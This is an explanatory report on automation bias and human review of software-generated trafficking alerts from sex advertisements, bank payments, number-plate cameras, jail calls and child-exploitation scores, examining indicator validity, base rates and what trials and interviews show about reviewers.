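# Automation bias and human review of machine-generated trafficking alerts in policing and social services

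## Trafficking alerts and the people who review them

Police forces, banks and children's services use software to look for signs of human trafficking in material that staff could not read in full, such as sex advertisements, card payments, number-plate records, phone calls from jail and family case files. A trafficking alert is a flag, score or lead from this software suggesting that a person, advertisement, payment, vehicle or family may be connected with trafficking. In most of these systems, a human reviewer has to look at the alert before anyone acts on it, and the organisations usually cite this reviewer as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. The best-known way this safeguard can fail is automation bias, in which reviewers rely on the software's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence themselves.

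### One alert, from payment to police

In 2024, monitoring software at the bank Santander's British arm flagged a 34-year-old man's account. According to The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking*, he was making regular payments to budget airlines, mobile phone providers and two classified-advertising sites, Vivastreet and Gumtree, where people advertise sexual services but also sell cars and computers. ThetaRay (2025), which supplies the software, also reports small cash withdrawals and flights to Romania. None of these activities is a crime, or even unusual on its own. The software flagged the account because the combination differed from what it had learned to treat as normal.

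The alert established nothing more than that. Stephen Jennings, who heads transaction monitoring at Santander, acknowledged to the Fuller Project that the tool cannot determine on its own which activity is genuine. A team of roughly 17 people reviews the alerts, looking at each customer as a whole and asking whether the transactions make sense. In this case the team reported the account to the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), which the bank says led to a trafficking network.

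The Star's *Santander uses AI tool to help bust human trafficking gangs in UK* (2025) reports that hundreds of alerts were passed to the NCA in about a year and that several gangs were broken up as a result. Both claims come from Santander, and the NCA declined to comment. The bank and its supplier are also the only sources for how the 34-year-old's case ended, and neither mentions a charge or a conviction.

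### What counts as trafficking

Human trafficking means recruiting or moving people through threat, force, fraud or the abuse of their vulnerability, in order to exploit them. The exploitation may be sexual or may involve forced labour. Under US law, victims need not have crossed a state line, but prosecutors have to prove force, fraud or coercion. However, neither the United Nations trafficking protocol of 2000 nor US federal law on sex trafficking requires proof of such means when the victim is under 18.

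An adult who sells sex by her own choice is not a trafficking victim, whatever the local law on prostitution. The difference is whether somebody else controls her, and alert software has to infer that from outward signs. A migrant who does sex work voluntarily may write poor English, charge less than British competitors and move often between cities. L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos, in *Identifying Sex Trafficking in Adult Services Websites*, point out that these three features also appear on lists of trafficking indicators.

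### The main kinds of alert

Advertisement-scraping tools copy sex advertisements from public websites into a database and look for links among them. Traffic Jam, made by the Pittsburgh company Marinus Analytics, tracks more than 20 US sites and another 100 platforms across 60 countries, according to *Testimony of Cara Jones* (Jones, 2025), the chief executive's evidence to a US House subcommittee. The company's software produces two kinds of alert. It compares faces in advertisements with pictures of missing people, and the company sends matches to special victims units and trafficking investigators. The company also offers British police STAR, which groups advertisements into networks, scores them for risk and ranks the networks. A reviewer can check a face match against other photographs, a tattoo or a date of birth. A risk score is harder to check because it concerns whether somebody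 is controlling the person in the picture.

In The Star's *How a US startup is using AI to stop human trafficking*, Jones showed a reporter some of the signs the company treats as warnings. She opened a random advertisement on her phone and found three: "new in the area" (others may have brought the woman there), "exotic Latina" (foreign nationals may be involved) and round-the-clock availability (an independent worker would normally set limits). Each reading is plausible but has an innocent alternative.

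Spotlight, a comparable tool for investigators in the United States and Canada, concentrates on children. Reason (2014) reported that Thorn, the non-profit that founded Spotlight, was already working on an "underage likelihood score" for advertisements, based partly on youthful texting language and key words. *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* (Runyon, 2025) describes the current version, in which the software predicts tags for the content and investigators include or exclude tags to rank likely juveniles first. Spotlight also compares advertisements with the missing-children records of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit.

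**Checklists** leave the scoring to the reviewer. L'Hoiry and his co-authors built the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), a checklist rather than software, with a northern English force that they call Cityshire Police. An officer reads a profile and ticks any of 26 indicators covering photographs, language and services, plus a 27th item, the "X Factor", for professional judgement. A total of 0 to 10 means low priority, 11 to 15 means the officer should consider investigating further, and 16 or more means high risk. Cityshire officers tried the first version for two months in 2020, using it to further screen profiles that Traffic Jam's software had already highlighted.

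Someone can reach the form's middle band on outward signs alone, even if nobody is controlling her. Suppose a 23-year-old works for herself out of hotel rooms, sees clients only there, and has advertised in other cities before. Her photographs and English are poor, and her prices are low. She calls herself "sweet" and "new in town", uses a peach emoji and leaves the question-and-answer section blank. These details add up to eleven ticks, which is enough for the middle band.

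**Bank transaction monitoring** long relied on fixed rules, such as an alert for any payment above a set sum. Traffickers' payments tend to be too small to trigger such alerts. ThetaRay gives the example of £37.98 paid every few days for advertising on an adult website. Newer systems learn each customer's usual activity and flag changes from it. ThetaRay's *The Invisible Threat* (2026), a marketing document, describes a model that weighs more than 30 risk factors and sends the analyst a profile explaining each alert, which the analyst can use to write a suspicious activity report for law enforcement. The explanation saves time, but it also means that analysts see the software's interpretation of a case before they form their own.

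**Number-plate movement flags** come from networks of roadside cameras. The simpler kind tells police when a listed vehicle enters a new area. Flock Safety's *Fighting What Hides in the Shadows* (2025) describes real-time alerts of this kind for vehicles linked to earlier trafficking cases. Other functions search for patterns, such as vehicles that often travel together or one that appears in several places. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) quotes a company announcement of alerts when "suspect vehicles" turn up in multiple states, which lists human trafficking among the relevant crimes. Stanley takes this to mean that the software now generates suspicion itself instead of helping police follow up existing suspicion, though "suspect vehicles" could also mean cars that police had already listed.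 He notes that outsiders know nothing about the algorithm's logic or error rates.

**Word flags in jail communications** cover calls, texts and emails between prisoners and people outside. In Broadband Breakfast's *Scrutinizing Jail Calls and Online Ads for Sex Can Catch Trafficking* (2026), the president of Securus Technologies, which sells phone service to jails, explained that the company flags words and patterns. Its analysts, many of them retired investigators, then pick out possible trafficking and report it to police. These alerts can contain unusually direct evidence. In an Alabama case described in the ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls*, a prisoner complained that a sex trafficking victim was too far away to control, and police went to the hotel where she was being sent and arrested her handler.

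**Exploitation risk scores in children's services** rate individual children rather than suspicious events. Bristol City Council built its score for child sexual exploitation in two stages. Analysts first added up known risk factors in police data, such as going missing. A predictive model then searched the council's Think Family Database for children who resembled those whom key workers had already identified as exploited. The database combined 35 datasets, including school, housing, police and welfare records, according to IICSA's *Predictive analytics*, part of the official inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales. The Bristol Cable (2021) reported that staff saw a number from 1 to 100 beside extracts from the case file, and that about 450 people had access. The council and the local police used their exploitation models for years before withdrawing them, and The Bristol Cable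 (2026) found that the authorities had later judged the tool "not fit" for use. Child sexual exploitation overlaps with trafficking but need not involve recruitment or movement.

### From alert to consequence

In all these systems, software produces alerts, a person or program sorts them by urgency (triage), a person reviews the most urgent ones, and an authority then acts, with consequences for whoever the alerts concerned. The people who decide differ by setting.

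| Setting | Alert | Who reviews | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank payments (Santander) | Account activity outside the normal pattern | About 17 bank analysts | The NCA investigates; the bank may close the account |
| Missing children (Spotlight) | Possible match between an advertisement and a missing child | NCMEC analysts | Local police search for the child |
| Jail communications (Securus) | Flagged words and patterns | The company's analysts, then police | Police and federal agents investigate; prosecutors bring charges |
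| Children's services (Bristol, now withdrawn) | Score from 1 to 100 | Social workers and other staff with access | Social workers decide which children to support first |

NCMEC's *Spotlight on AI* (2025) describes the case of a 14-year-old in Florida who had run away repeatedly from foster care. For more than two years, there were few leads. NCMEC analysts used the Spotlight tool to find a possible match with an escort advertisement and contacted law enforcement. Miami-Dade police found the girl and arrested her trafficker.

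Some of the most important decisions are made before a reviewer opens a case. The software maker, sometimes with the customer, chooses which signs count and how strong they have to be. Triage then removes nearly all the data. Broadband Breakfast reported that before the February 2026 Super Bowl in California, analysts reduced about 20 million data points from sex advertisements to 60 or 70 packages of leads for the local task force. An officer who works through such packages can reject a bad lead but cannot see what triage left out.

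Reviewing an alert and acting on it also tend to fall to different organisations. The NCA officer who receives a disclosure from Santander has a lead that bank staff have already endorsed, and the bank analyst does not decide whether officers act on it. The bank does control the account. In an enforcement case over Santander's money-laundering controls, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority criticised the bank for delays in investigating alerts and closing suspicious accounts, according to the law firm Hickman & Rose's *Santander Bank*. A bank in that position has a regulatory reason to close an account early, whether or not police take up the case. Prosecutors later choose the charges and courts judge them, while immigration officials and family courts may make separate decisions about the same people.

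### How a reviewer can go wrong

Researchers use a handful of terms for the ways in which people misuse a machine's advice. The examples here are invented.

- **Automation bias** is relying on a machine's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. An analyst sees "high risk" beside an advertisement and forwards it to police without opening the woman's other profiles.
- A **commission error** is acting on a machine's wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. An officer detains a driver because of a movement flag, with the delivery schedule that explains the journeys lying on the passenger seat.
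- An **omission error** is missing a real problem because the machine did not flag it. A social worker closes the file of a girl with a low exploitation score, leaving unread a teacher's note about an older man who collects her from school.
- **Algorithm aversion** is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. A detective who once chased a mistaken face match ignores the next ten, though most of them are correct.
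- **Selective adherence** is following a machine's output when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. An officer who assumes that Romanian women in the sex trade are trafficked accepts a high score on a Romanian woman's advertisement and dismisses the same score on a British woman's.

Automation bias describes how someone reached a decision, while commission and omission errors are decisions that turned out wrong. The analyst in the first example may happen to be right, and a reviewer who weighs everything carefully can still send police to the wrong address. Counting wrong decisions therefore measures automation bias only if the researcher also knows what the reviewer would have decided without the machine.

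### The harms on each side

When an alert wrongly implicates a person, the harm depends on who acts on it. Police may stop her car, search her flat or arrest her. If she is a migrant without secure status, a welfare check can end in deportation. A bank may freeze or close her account, often without her learning why. Olivia Snow, a sex worker and researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Fuller Project that she cannot send money from her account and only suspects the reason. A family whose child receives a high score may face an investigation into its home life and, at worst, the child's removal.

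When no alert appears, or a reviewer wrongly dismisses one, the exploitation continues. Jones testified that many children had appeared in sex advertisements before the official dates of their disappearance, so there was a chance to intervene before anyone was searching. Missed victims are also much harder to count than people wrongly stopped, because a victim nobody finds leaves no complaint or case file.

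The same person can suffer both kinds of harm. If the software correctly flags a woman as trafficked but the officers who arrive treat her as an offender or an immigration case, she gets no help and may then have good reason to hide from other officers.

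## How often a trafficking alert is right

How often people suffer these harms depends first on how often the alerts are right. The useful figure for a reviewer is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Calculating it requires a researcher to establish, without relying on the software, which alerts in a batch really concerned trafficking, which is rarely possible. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025), a US study that connects advertisements across websites, points to the lack of large-scale, verifiable "ground truth", a record of which advertisements really featured victims. Most of the published research concerns sex advertisements, which anyone can copy in bulk. Bank payments and prisoners' phone calls are private, so outsiders know even less about alerts based on them.

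### What stands in for the truth

The simplest method is to count indicators. A researcher takes a list of warning signs, converts each into something software can search for, and treats an advertisement as more suspicious the more signs it contains. Giommoni and Ikwu (2021), in *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market*, did this with 17,362 advertisements for female sex workers on the largest British site. They began with the trafficking indicators published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, but many were unusable because an advertisement does not reveal whether a woman shows fear or feels that she cannot leave. The signs they had to drop were among the closest to the legal meaning of trafficking. They ended up with ten, including the use of "we" or "she" in place of "I", which may mean that somebody else wrote the text, and a phone number that appeared in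 more than one advertisement.

Of the British advertisements, 19.0% had no indicator, 58.3% had one, 21.3% had two and 1.7% had three or more. None had more than four. An earlier study by Ibanez and Suthers looked for seven indicators in 1,436 advertisements from Hawaii and found at least one in 82% of them. The British share is 81% at the same threshold and zero at a threshold of five, so the researcher's choice of threshold can put four-fifths of the British market under suspicion or none of it. Comparing figures that use different thresholds could also make Hawaii's market look far more suspicious than Britain's. Neither study had data on how many of the women somebody was controlling.

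Machine-learning classifiers run into the same difficulty at an earlier stage. Developers train a classifier on labelled advertisements, then test it on others that they held back. Since no large collection of confirmed cases exists, they have to label the advertisements some other way.

One substitute is a "hard identifier", such as a phone number or email address that several advertisements share. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), a thesis, used phone numbers to sort 87,595 advertisements from the defunct US site Backpage among 5,244 vendors, then trained a language model to recognise each vendor's writing style. The model reached a macro-F1 score of 0.87 out of 1. For each vendor, this score combines the share of the model's attributions that were right with the share of the vendor's advertisements that it found, and the result is averaged over all vendors.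 This is a good result for recognising authors, but it does not measure trafficking, because a woman who works alone also has a writing style and a phone number. The authorship labels were also imperfect, since some of the model's apparent mistakes suggested that two "vendors" were the same one.

A shared phone number is ambiguous evidence of control, because a trafficker may answer the phone for several victims, but women who work together for safety may also share a number. Giommoni and Ikwu cite a study of 795 profiles in south-west England, in which 73 shared a number with at least one other sex worker, forming 31 groups of two to five people.

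Other developers ask experts to mark each advertisement as "of interest" or grade how suspicious it looks. The classifier's reported accuracy is then the rate at which it agrees with those experts. If the experts wrongly believe that "new in town" is a sign of trafficking, the classifier learns to flag advertisements containing that phrase, and the test counts those flags as correct. Testing on advertisements held back from training does not expose the mistake, because the same experts labelled those too.

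Giommoni and Ikwu make three objections to this research. Some researchers claim in their titles to detect trafficking when their methods at best pick out advertisements that deserve a closer look. The choice of indicators is often arbitrary. One team, for example, counted a link to an outside website as a warning sign, citing an earlier study that relied on unspecified advice from law enforcement. Researchers also often measure the indicators subjectively, such as by judging a woman's English to be poor without saying what standard they applied.

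The indicator lists are also partly based on one another. Ibanez and Suthers followed the UN list. According to Giommoni and Ikwu, that list rests mostly on expert opinion and was a starting point for other organisations' lists. L'Hoiry and colleagues built their checklist, STIM, from studies of this kind and from interviews with 26 experts, who largely repeated the indicators already in the literature. Several lists may therefore agree only because they share a source.

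Recent language models have improved the software but have not solved the problem of labels. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) trains models to spot job advertisements that traffickers may be using for recruitment. It labels a job advertisement "risky" if its phone number also appears on an escort website, and human coders then look for signs such as vague duties and promises of high pay. But an escort business that recruits willing workers could also use the same number in both places. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) reports impressive performance on a large set of real advertisements, but warns that such tools must not conflate consensual sex work with trafficking. A better model may extract more from an advertisement, but the text may not show whether somebody is controlling the woman.

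### A test against investigated cases

In *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads*, Lugo-Graulich (2022) used the files of closed US investigations to find out which signs distinguish trafficking. Her team read the files it had collected and decided whether the facts met the federal definition of sex trafficking. For a set of mostly massage cases, it relied on outcomes that another researcher had confirmed with prosecuting agencies. The final sample contained 1,586 advertisements from 318 cases in seven states. Of these, 79% belonged to trafficking cases and 9% to cases without trafficking. The other 12% were unclassified because the files held too little detail.

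Of the 27 indicators the team tested, only four strongly predicted trafficking. The table gives the main results for non-massage escort advertisements, after controlling for the other indicators.

| Sign in the advertisement | Association with trafficking |
| --- | --- |
| Disguised phone number (words or emojis among the digits) | Almost 12 times as likely |
| Stated ethnicity of the person advertised | Over 5 times as likely |
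| Assurances that she is trustworthy | Over 4 times as likely |
| Language suggesting youth | Over 4 times as likely, but possibly an effect of the sample |
| Round-the-clock availability | 10% less likely |
| "New in town" and similar phrases | Over 70% less likely |
| Stated age under 23, prices, several providers, client screening | No reliable association |

These results cast doubt on some of the signs in current use. Of the three warning signs that Cara Jones of Marinus Analytics gave a reporter, only the mention of ethnicity was associated with trafficking in Lugo-Graulich's data. Being new in the area and being available around the clock were both associated with its absence. STIM's first version rated an advertisement as riskier if it said "new in town", used emojis or offered only in-calls (the client comes to the sex worker), but none of these predicted trafficking in the US sample.

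Photographs were no better at indicating trafficking. Pictures of people who looked suspiciously young were three to four times as common in the non-trafficking and unclassified advertisements as in the trafficking ones, although investigators named a youthful look as one of their top criteria for choosing whom to investigate. Filters can make an adult look younger, make-up can make a child look older, and the picture may show someone else.

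Advertisers disguise phone numbers so that scraping software cannot collect them. Because a disguised number is also the strongest sign, some of the advertisements most closely associated with trafficking may be the hardest to link by phone number.

The study is the best available evidence on indicators, but it does not show how often an alert is right in everyday use. Police had already used some of the tested signs to decide which advertisements to investigate, so those signs were bound to be common in the files. Language suggesting youth is the clearest example, and Lugo-Graulich advises caution about it. The comparison group had only about 140 advertisements, and many of them had attracted an investigator's attention, so they represent the ordinary market poorly. Two of the four successful signs, the disguised number and the stated ethnicity, did not work for massage advertisements. *Unconventional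 Wisdom* (2024), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US agency that funded the research, says that the results need replication and that advertisements alone are not enough to establish trafficking.

### What the police trials measured

STIM has spread widely without a comparable test. Its developers said in their first paper that they were not offering final proof that it worked. Their evidence was a focus group with the officers from the first trial. The paper describes one false positive, in which STIM rated a profile as highly indicative of trafficking but officers knew the woman as an independent sex worker. Officers also worried that STIM might miss victims if colleagues simply entered the data and acted on the score.

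In response to the officers' comments, the developers put more weight on how explicit the photographs were. Later revisions have also drawn on officers' feedback. In *Embedding critical reflective practice in policing*, L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos (2024) explain that every organisation using STIM must attend feedback sessions every 6 to 12 months, and they report on sessions with nine police forces and an intelligence unit. The sessions can keep the list up to date as the market changes, but they collect officers' beliefs about the signs, which may be wrong for the same reasons as the original list. The paper does not assess STIM's accuracy, and outsiders cannot easily test it because the current version is confidential for operational reasons.

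The available figures come from users. According to the University of Sheffield's *Protecting individuals at risk of human trafficking*, 16 British forces have adopted STIM. Thames Valley Police scored over 128 advertisements with it and made 40 visits, which led to "dozens of individuals safeguarded", multiple arrests and five live investigations. Some of the people concerned may have been in serious danger, but the force does not say how many visits found no trafficking, and safeguarding can cover help for a vulnerable person whom nobody is exploiting. The force also does not say what happened to the women whose advertisements scored low, so its figures cannot show how many victims STIM missed.

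The Danish Centre Against Human Trafficking has worked with the developers on a semi-automated version, because Danish charities were checking thousands of advertisements by hand every day. The university's account gives no error rate for this version. Automation would save a lot of work, but if an indicator is misleading, the software will apply the mistake to every advertisement it reads.

Traffic Jam's risk scores had a longer trial. The Police STAR Fund, which supports research in British policing, describes a 2024/25 project in which Essex Police, Greater Manchester Police and Marinus Analytics consulted survivors, charities and academics about the signs of trafficking and how heavily to weight them. Software then ranked advertisements by risk instead of by date, as the old system had. After eight months of operational use, the partners called the measurable outcomes "modest". They also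 questioned the choice and weighting of risk factors, and whether the software was detecting advertisers' marketing strategies instead of danger. The fund's summary also mentions a shortage of staff to follow up the alerts, which may have contributed to the modest outcomes, so the trial does not establish how accurate the scores were.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even if a tool performed well, most of its alerts could still be wrong, because trafficking may be rare among the cases it screens. Three quantities determine the positive predictive value (PPV). The base rate, *b*, is the share of all screened cases that really involve trafficking. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those cases that the tool flags. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of the remaining cases that it flags by mistake. Then:

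PPV = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top line counts the correct alerts, and the bottom line counts all alerts.

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 advertisements involve trafficking, and that a tool flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. These three percentages are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for a working tool. The tool would flag 160 of the 200 trafficking advertisements and miss 40. It would also flag 980 of the other 9,800, so only 160 of its 1,140 alerts, or 14%, would be correct.

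The next table keeps the same tool and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 79% | 6,320 | 210 | 97% |

The last row uses the share of trafficking advertisements in Lugo-Graulich's sample. If a developer tested this tool on a similar sample, 97% of its alerts would be correct. If police then used the same tool on a market where the base rate was 2%, only 14% of its alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts in a validation study therefore means little to police unless they also know how common trafficking was in the test data.

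Overall accuracy can be similarly misleading. At a base rate of 2%, the example tool sorts 8,980 of the 10,000 advertisements correctly, or about 90%. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would find no victims.

Choosing better indicators does not easily solve this problem either. The strongest sign in the US study was a disguised phone number, which had a twelvefold effect. The study's type of regression measures changes in odds. If the effect is a twelvefold increase in odds, and 2% of advertisements with an ordinary number involve trafficking, then about 20% of those with a disguised number do, and four out of five alerts based on that sign would still be wrong. For half the alerts in the 10,000-advertisement example to be correct, the tool would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.6% without missing any more victims.

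The same calculation applies to alerts about payments, journeys and children's files, though the base rates will differ. A bank that screens all its customers probably has a much lower base rate than a police force that screens sex advertisements. A face match with a missing child is different because the reviewer can check it directly. A correct match with a child in a sex advertisement is strong evidence of exploitation, whatever the base rate.

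### What this does to a reviewer

At the assumed 2% base rate, a reviewer who opens 20 alerts a day will find about three that are correct. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right 86% of the time but would miss every victim the software had found. Trusting every alert would mean sending forward roughly six wrong cases for each correct one. To do better than either, she needs to be able to distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

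Experience may not teach a reviewer to judge which alerts are right. A bank analyst who sends a report to the authorities may never learn what they found. Police reviewers are closer to the outcome, but it can be unclear even to them. Lugo-Graulich's team had access to closed case files and still could not classify 12% of its advertisements. The National Institute of Justice says that prosecutors often settle for a lesser charge because trafficking is hard to prove, and that police may arrest someone for prostitution and only later realise that she had a trafficker. A reviewer who looked up the charge or the arrest could therefore wrongly conclude that a correct alert was false.

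A human reviewer may be judging by the same signs as the software. US researchers who tested trafficking indicators showed their results to a focus group of 11 police and prosecution staff and two victim advocates. The group was surprised that several indicators had failed, because its members usually read them as signs of trafficking. If such a reviewer receives an alert based on "new in town", sees the phrase in the advertisement and agrees, her agreement adds no evidence. Reading advertisements by hand is not a dependable alternative to software either. Kjellgren (2023), in a briefing for Scottish policing, criticises both manual review of escort advertisements and the uncritical use of machine learning as inaccurate.

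Officers recognised the false positive in the first STIM trial because they knew the woman from their own contacts, which the profile did not include. To correct mistakes that rereading the advertisement would not reveal, reviewers need other sources, such as missing-person records, earlier police contacts or a support worker who has met the woman.

### Leads and identifications

Developers answer much of this criticism by saying that they offer their tools as a source of leads, not as a way to identify victims. L'Hoiry and his co-authors describe STIM as an aid to triage, to be used alongside officers' knowledge. L'Hoiry is also quoted in CARE's *Digital tool helps uk police identify sex trafficking victims* as saying that STIM "still relies on human intervention". Giommoni and Ikwu criticise other researchers, but they too recommend their ten indicators only as a quick screen before a more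 thorough check.

The argument for using the tool despite its false alerts is sound when the next step is quick and does little harm. If an officer picked 1,140 of the 10,000 advertisements at random, about 23 would involve trafficking, whereas 160 of the tool's 1,140 alerts do. That is a large gain for the same amount of reading, even though most alerts are wrong. An officer who spends ten minutes checking an independent sex worker's phone number against existing records does that person little harm.

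However, the gain depends on the assumed detection and false alarm rates. If the indicators are useless and the tool flags 10% of both groups, only 2% of the alerts are correct, and police would do as well by choosing advertisements at random. Calling the output a lead makes each mistake less harmful, but somebody still has to show that the leads are better than chance.

The reply is weaker still when the next step is a police visit or a closed bank account, because the person concerned is harmed before anyone has established whether the alert was right. In *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, Holt, Kenway and Berry object to STIM on these grounds, arguing that it relies on false assumptions about sex work and gives police more power over sex workers. L'Hoiry and his co-authors answer that regular feedback sessions reduce the danger by leading officers to question their own assumptions.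 Their evidence is what officers said in those sessions, and it does not include a count of unnecessary visits before and after.

A risk score can also make it hard to treat an alert as only a lead. In the Traffic Jam trial, some practitioners felt obliged to act on a flagged risk even when they doubted it or did not fully understand it. The project's partners suggested that future versions might drop risk as the central idea and give officers descriptions of active local networks. A reviewer can check whether two advertisements share a phone number or a photograph, then look for evidence of who controls them.

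## What is known about trafficking alerts in use

The most useful figure for judging human review would be the share of wrong alerts that reviewers accept. None of the interview studies, official accounts and news reports described below gives this figure, though police forces or banks may hold unpublished ones. To calculate it, a researcher would need to know what each reviewer decided and what was really happening to the person concerned. Deeb-Swihart's *Human-Centered Approach To Technology To Combat Human Trafficking* (2022) called for studies of how these tools affect investigators' decisions in actual use. *Responsible Research and Innovation Approach to Assessing the Implications of Anti-Trafficking Technologies* (Moyo, Albayaydh and colleagues, 2025) still described the tools' risks as understudied. The direct evidence comes mostly from people who use the tools, sell them or appear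 in their databases.

### How investigators check a lead

For her dissertation, Deeb-Swihart interviewed 16 current and former law enforcement staff, 15 American and one Canadian, who had all worked on trafficking cases. Nine started cases only from tips, such as calls from patrol officers, hotlines or the public. The other seven also looked for cases themselves, typically by searching sex advertisements with software tools such as Traffic Jam or Spotlight. In these searches, the investigator, not the software, often picked out the suspicious advertisement. One said he could open Traffic Jam and look for someone who "looks kinda young" or who might not be working on her own.

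Investigators then tried to find out who the person was. The same man would enter her phone number into Facebook and Google, run her picture through Traffic Jam's image search, and search police databases for any name he found. A colleague elsewhere looked for old police reports, hotel records and surveillance video. Most investigators who used commercial records databases said the results were often inaccurate and they had to verify them elsewhere. One investigator said it often took three or four interviews with a victim to get the whole story. If investigators usually work like this, they search for their own evidence before they believe a result, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts.

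Deeb-Swihart asked participants about their working methods and technological needs, but did not observe how they handled wrong leads. Most came from larger, more specialised departments, and many had chosen trafficking work. She cites a 2017 figure that only 10% of US police departments had data-mining tools. An officer who receives an occasional trafficking alert among other duties may check it far less thoroughly than her participants would.

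Even a thorough check can go wrong if the investigator sets out to confirm the lead. Deeb-Swihart describes investigators looking for information that may confirm trafficking, and ordinary details, such as advertisements in several cities, can look like confirmation. Poorly connected software makes mistakes more likely. One investigator needed about five programs to identify one person and sometimes forgot what he had just looked up when he switched tabs.

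Police also make serious mistakes without software. Barrick, Panichelli and colleagues (2020), in *Law enforcement identification of potential trafficking victims*, describe a survey of 175 local officers in one US state, of whom only 17% had received formal training on trafficking. Nearly two-thirds got their information only from the mass media, including films such as *Taken*. In another study they cite, researchers reread 530 case files that police had not classified as trafficking and found clear evidence of trafficking in 6% and some evidence in another 3%, or about 48 cases in all.

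Software might reduce these omissions by showing an untrained officer a link they would overlook, but that officer may be the least able to question a wrong alert. Researchers would have to compare similar officers with and without the software to find out which effect is larger, and neither Deeb-Swihart nor Barrick and her colleagues did so.

### What users and developers recommend

Moyo and colleagues interviewed 13 people in the United States and Britain: a serving detective, two retired police officers, and a mix of computer scientists, anti-trafficking specialists and a criminologist. Participants worried about a substantial rate of misclassification, which they blamed on the shortage of confirmed cases and the use of red-flag lists. The paper gives no figure for this rate. Participants also said that people sometimes misinterpret a tool's results, so the software is not always the main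 cause of a mistake.

Participants strongly recommended keeping people involved, from labelling the training data to making the final decision, to protect against false positives. They also wanted software to explain its results in terms users could understand. These are reasonable proposals from people who know the tools, but the study did not test them. It included no trial in which reviewers received correct and incorrect alerts, with or without explanations.

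Deeb-Swihart is more doubtful about human review. She reviewed computing research on trafficking and found that most papers used people only to label training data. Researchers rarely asked experts to assess the software's results afterwards. She warned that users might not act as safeguards, because the system could change their behaviour. Testing only the software cannot detect this problem, which arises when somebody reads the output and decides what to do.

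Moyo and colleagues repeat estimates that Spotlight has helped to identify more than 17,000 children and that Traffic Jam saved over 70,000 hours of investigation time in 2020. If these figures are accurate, the tools have been very valuable to short-staffed units. But any estimate of hours saved depends on an assumption about how long the work would have taken by hand. Time saved also does not show that officers reviewed alerts carefully, because they would save the most time by approving every alert unread. The paper does not estimate how many of the children police would have found by other means, or report how many identifications were mistaken.

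### The Super Bowl operation in Santa Clara County

Officials rarely publish totals for operations that rely heavily on such leads, but they did for the policing around the February 2026 Super Bowl in Santa Clara County, California. According to Broadband Breakfast, a county task force and dozens of partner agencies recovered 73 trafficking victims, ten of them minors, and arrested 29 suspected traffickers. One set of leads was the 60 to 70 packages that analysts had picked from about 20 million data points in sex advertisements. Another came from jail communications that Securus's software had flagged. Securus staff worked in the command centre alongside police and survivor advocates.

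The district attorney's office announced the totals, but the description of the software's role comes from a webinar that Securus co-hosted, with its president, Kevin Elder, on the panel. The published figures do not include wrong leads or people police stopped without cause. They also do not separate victims found through the packages from those found through jail calls, tips or ordinary police work.

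The same totals could therefore come from very different operations. Both columns in this table are invented, and each assumes that police acted on every correct package.

| | Operation A | Operation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages of leads from advertisements | 65 | 65 |
| Correct packages | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong packages that reviewers rejected | 12 of 15 | 5 of 55 |
| Wrong packages that police acted on | 3 | 50 |
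| Victims found through the packages | 65 | 13 |
| Victims found in other ways | 8 | 60 |
| Total victims announced | 73 | 73 |

Reviewers caught 80% of the wrong packages in operation A and only 9% in operation B, but the public would hear the same result.

There are some clues about the quality of the real leads. Analysts flagged advertisements that showed several people at once or someone who appeared underage. In Lugo-Graulich's study of closed US cases, neither sign distinguished trafficking from other advertisements. But in one case the analysts traced an advertisement's photographs to the original Facebook profile behind eight fake ones, a link an officer can check by comparing the pictures.

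The totals also don't show what police would have achieved without the software. Cheryl Csiky, a survivor advocate on the panel, said that operations take place all year but that big events bring the money for a coordinated push. Extra officers might have found more victims even without the software. The region used the same model again during the summer's World Cup matches, when officials reported 53 survivors and 25 arrests. Comparing the two operations can't isolate the software's effect because both used the same approach.

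Csiky also recalled an investigator who doubted a case because the couple involved were married. A reviewer who rejects a correct lead for that reason misses a case that the software had caught. Elder described artificial intelligence as the next step for Securus and said trained people would review every flag: "We're not letting the AI just run wild with that." Outsiders could judge this promise better if the company published how many flags each analyst handles and rejects.

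### The people in the databases

Critics describe harms that police totals do not count. According to The Fuller Project, Forbes reporters found that Spotlight had collected advertisements by genuine sex workers, often without the workers' knowledge, alongside those of exploited children. Police used the data to monitor women from afar and did not intervene when the women were in danger. Engadget's *Sex, lies, and surveillance* had earlier accused Thorn, which owns Spotlight, of helping police profile and track sex workers without their consent.

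If the Forbes account is right, the women were at risk even though officers were looking at their records. Requiring a person to review each alert would not have helped them, because the failure came after the review. The Fuller Project's summary does not give the number of women, so it is unclear how common this was.

The investigators in Deeb-Swihart's study gave a more favourable picture. They all told her they had no interest in prosecuting voluntary sex workers and wanted to help those who needed it. The two accounts are compatible, since police can decline to arrest a woman but still keep her photographs and phone number in a searchable database. These investigators were also specialists, and other officers with access to the same tools may have different attitudes.

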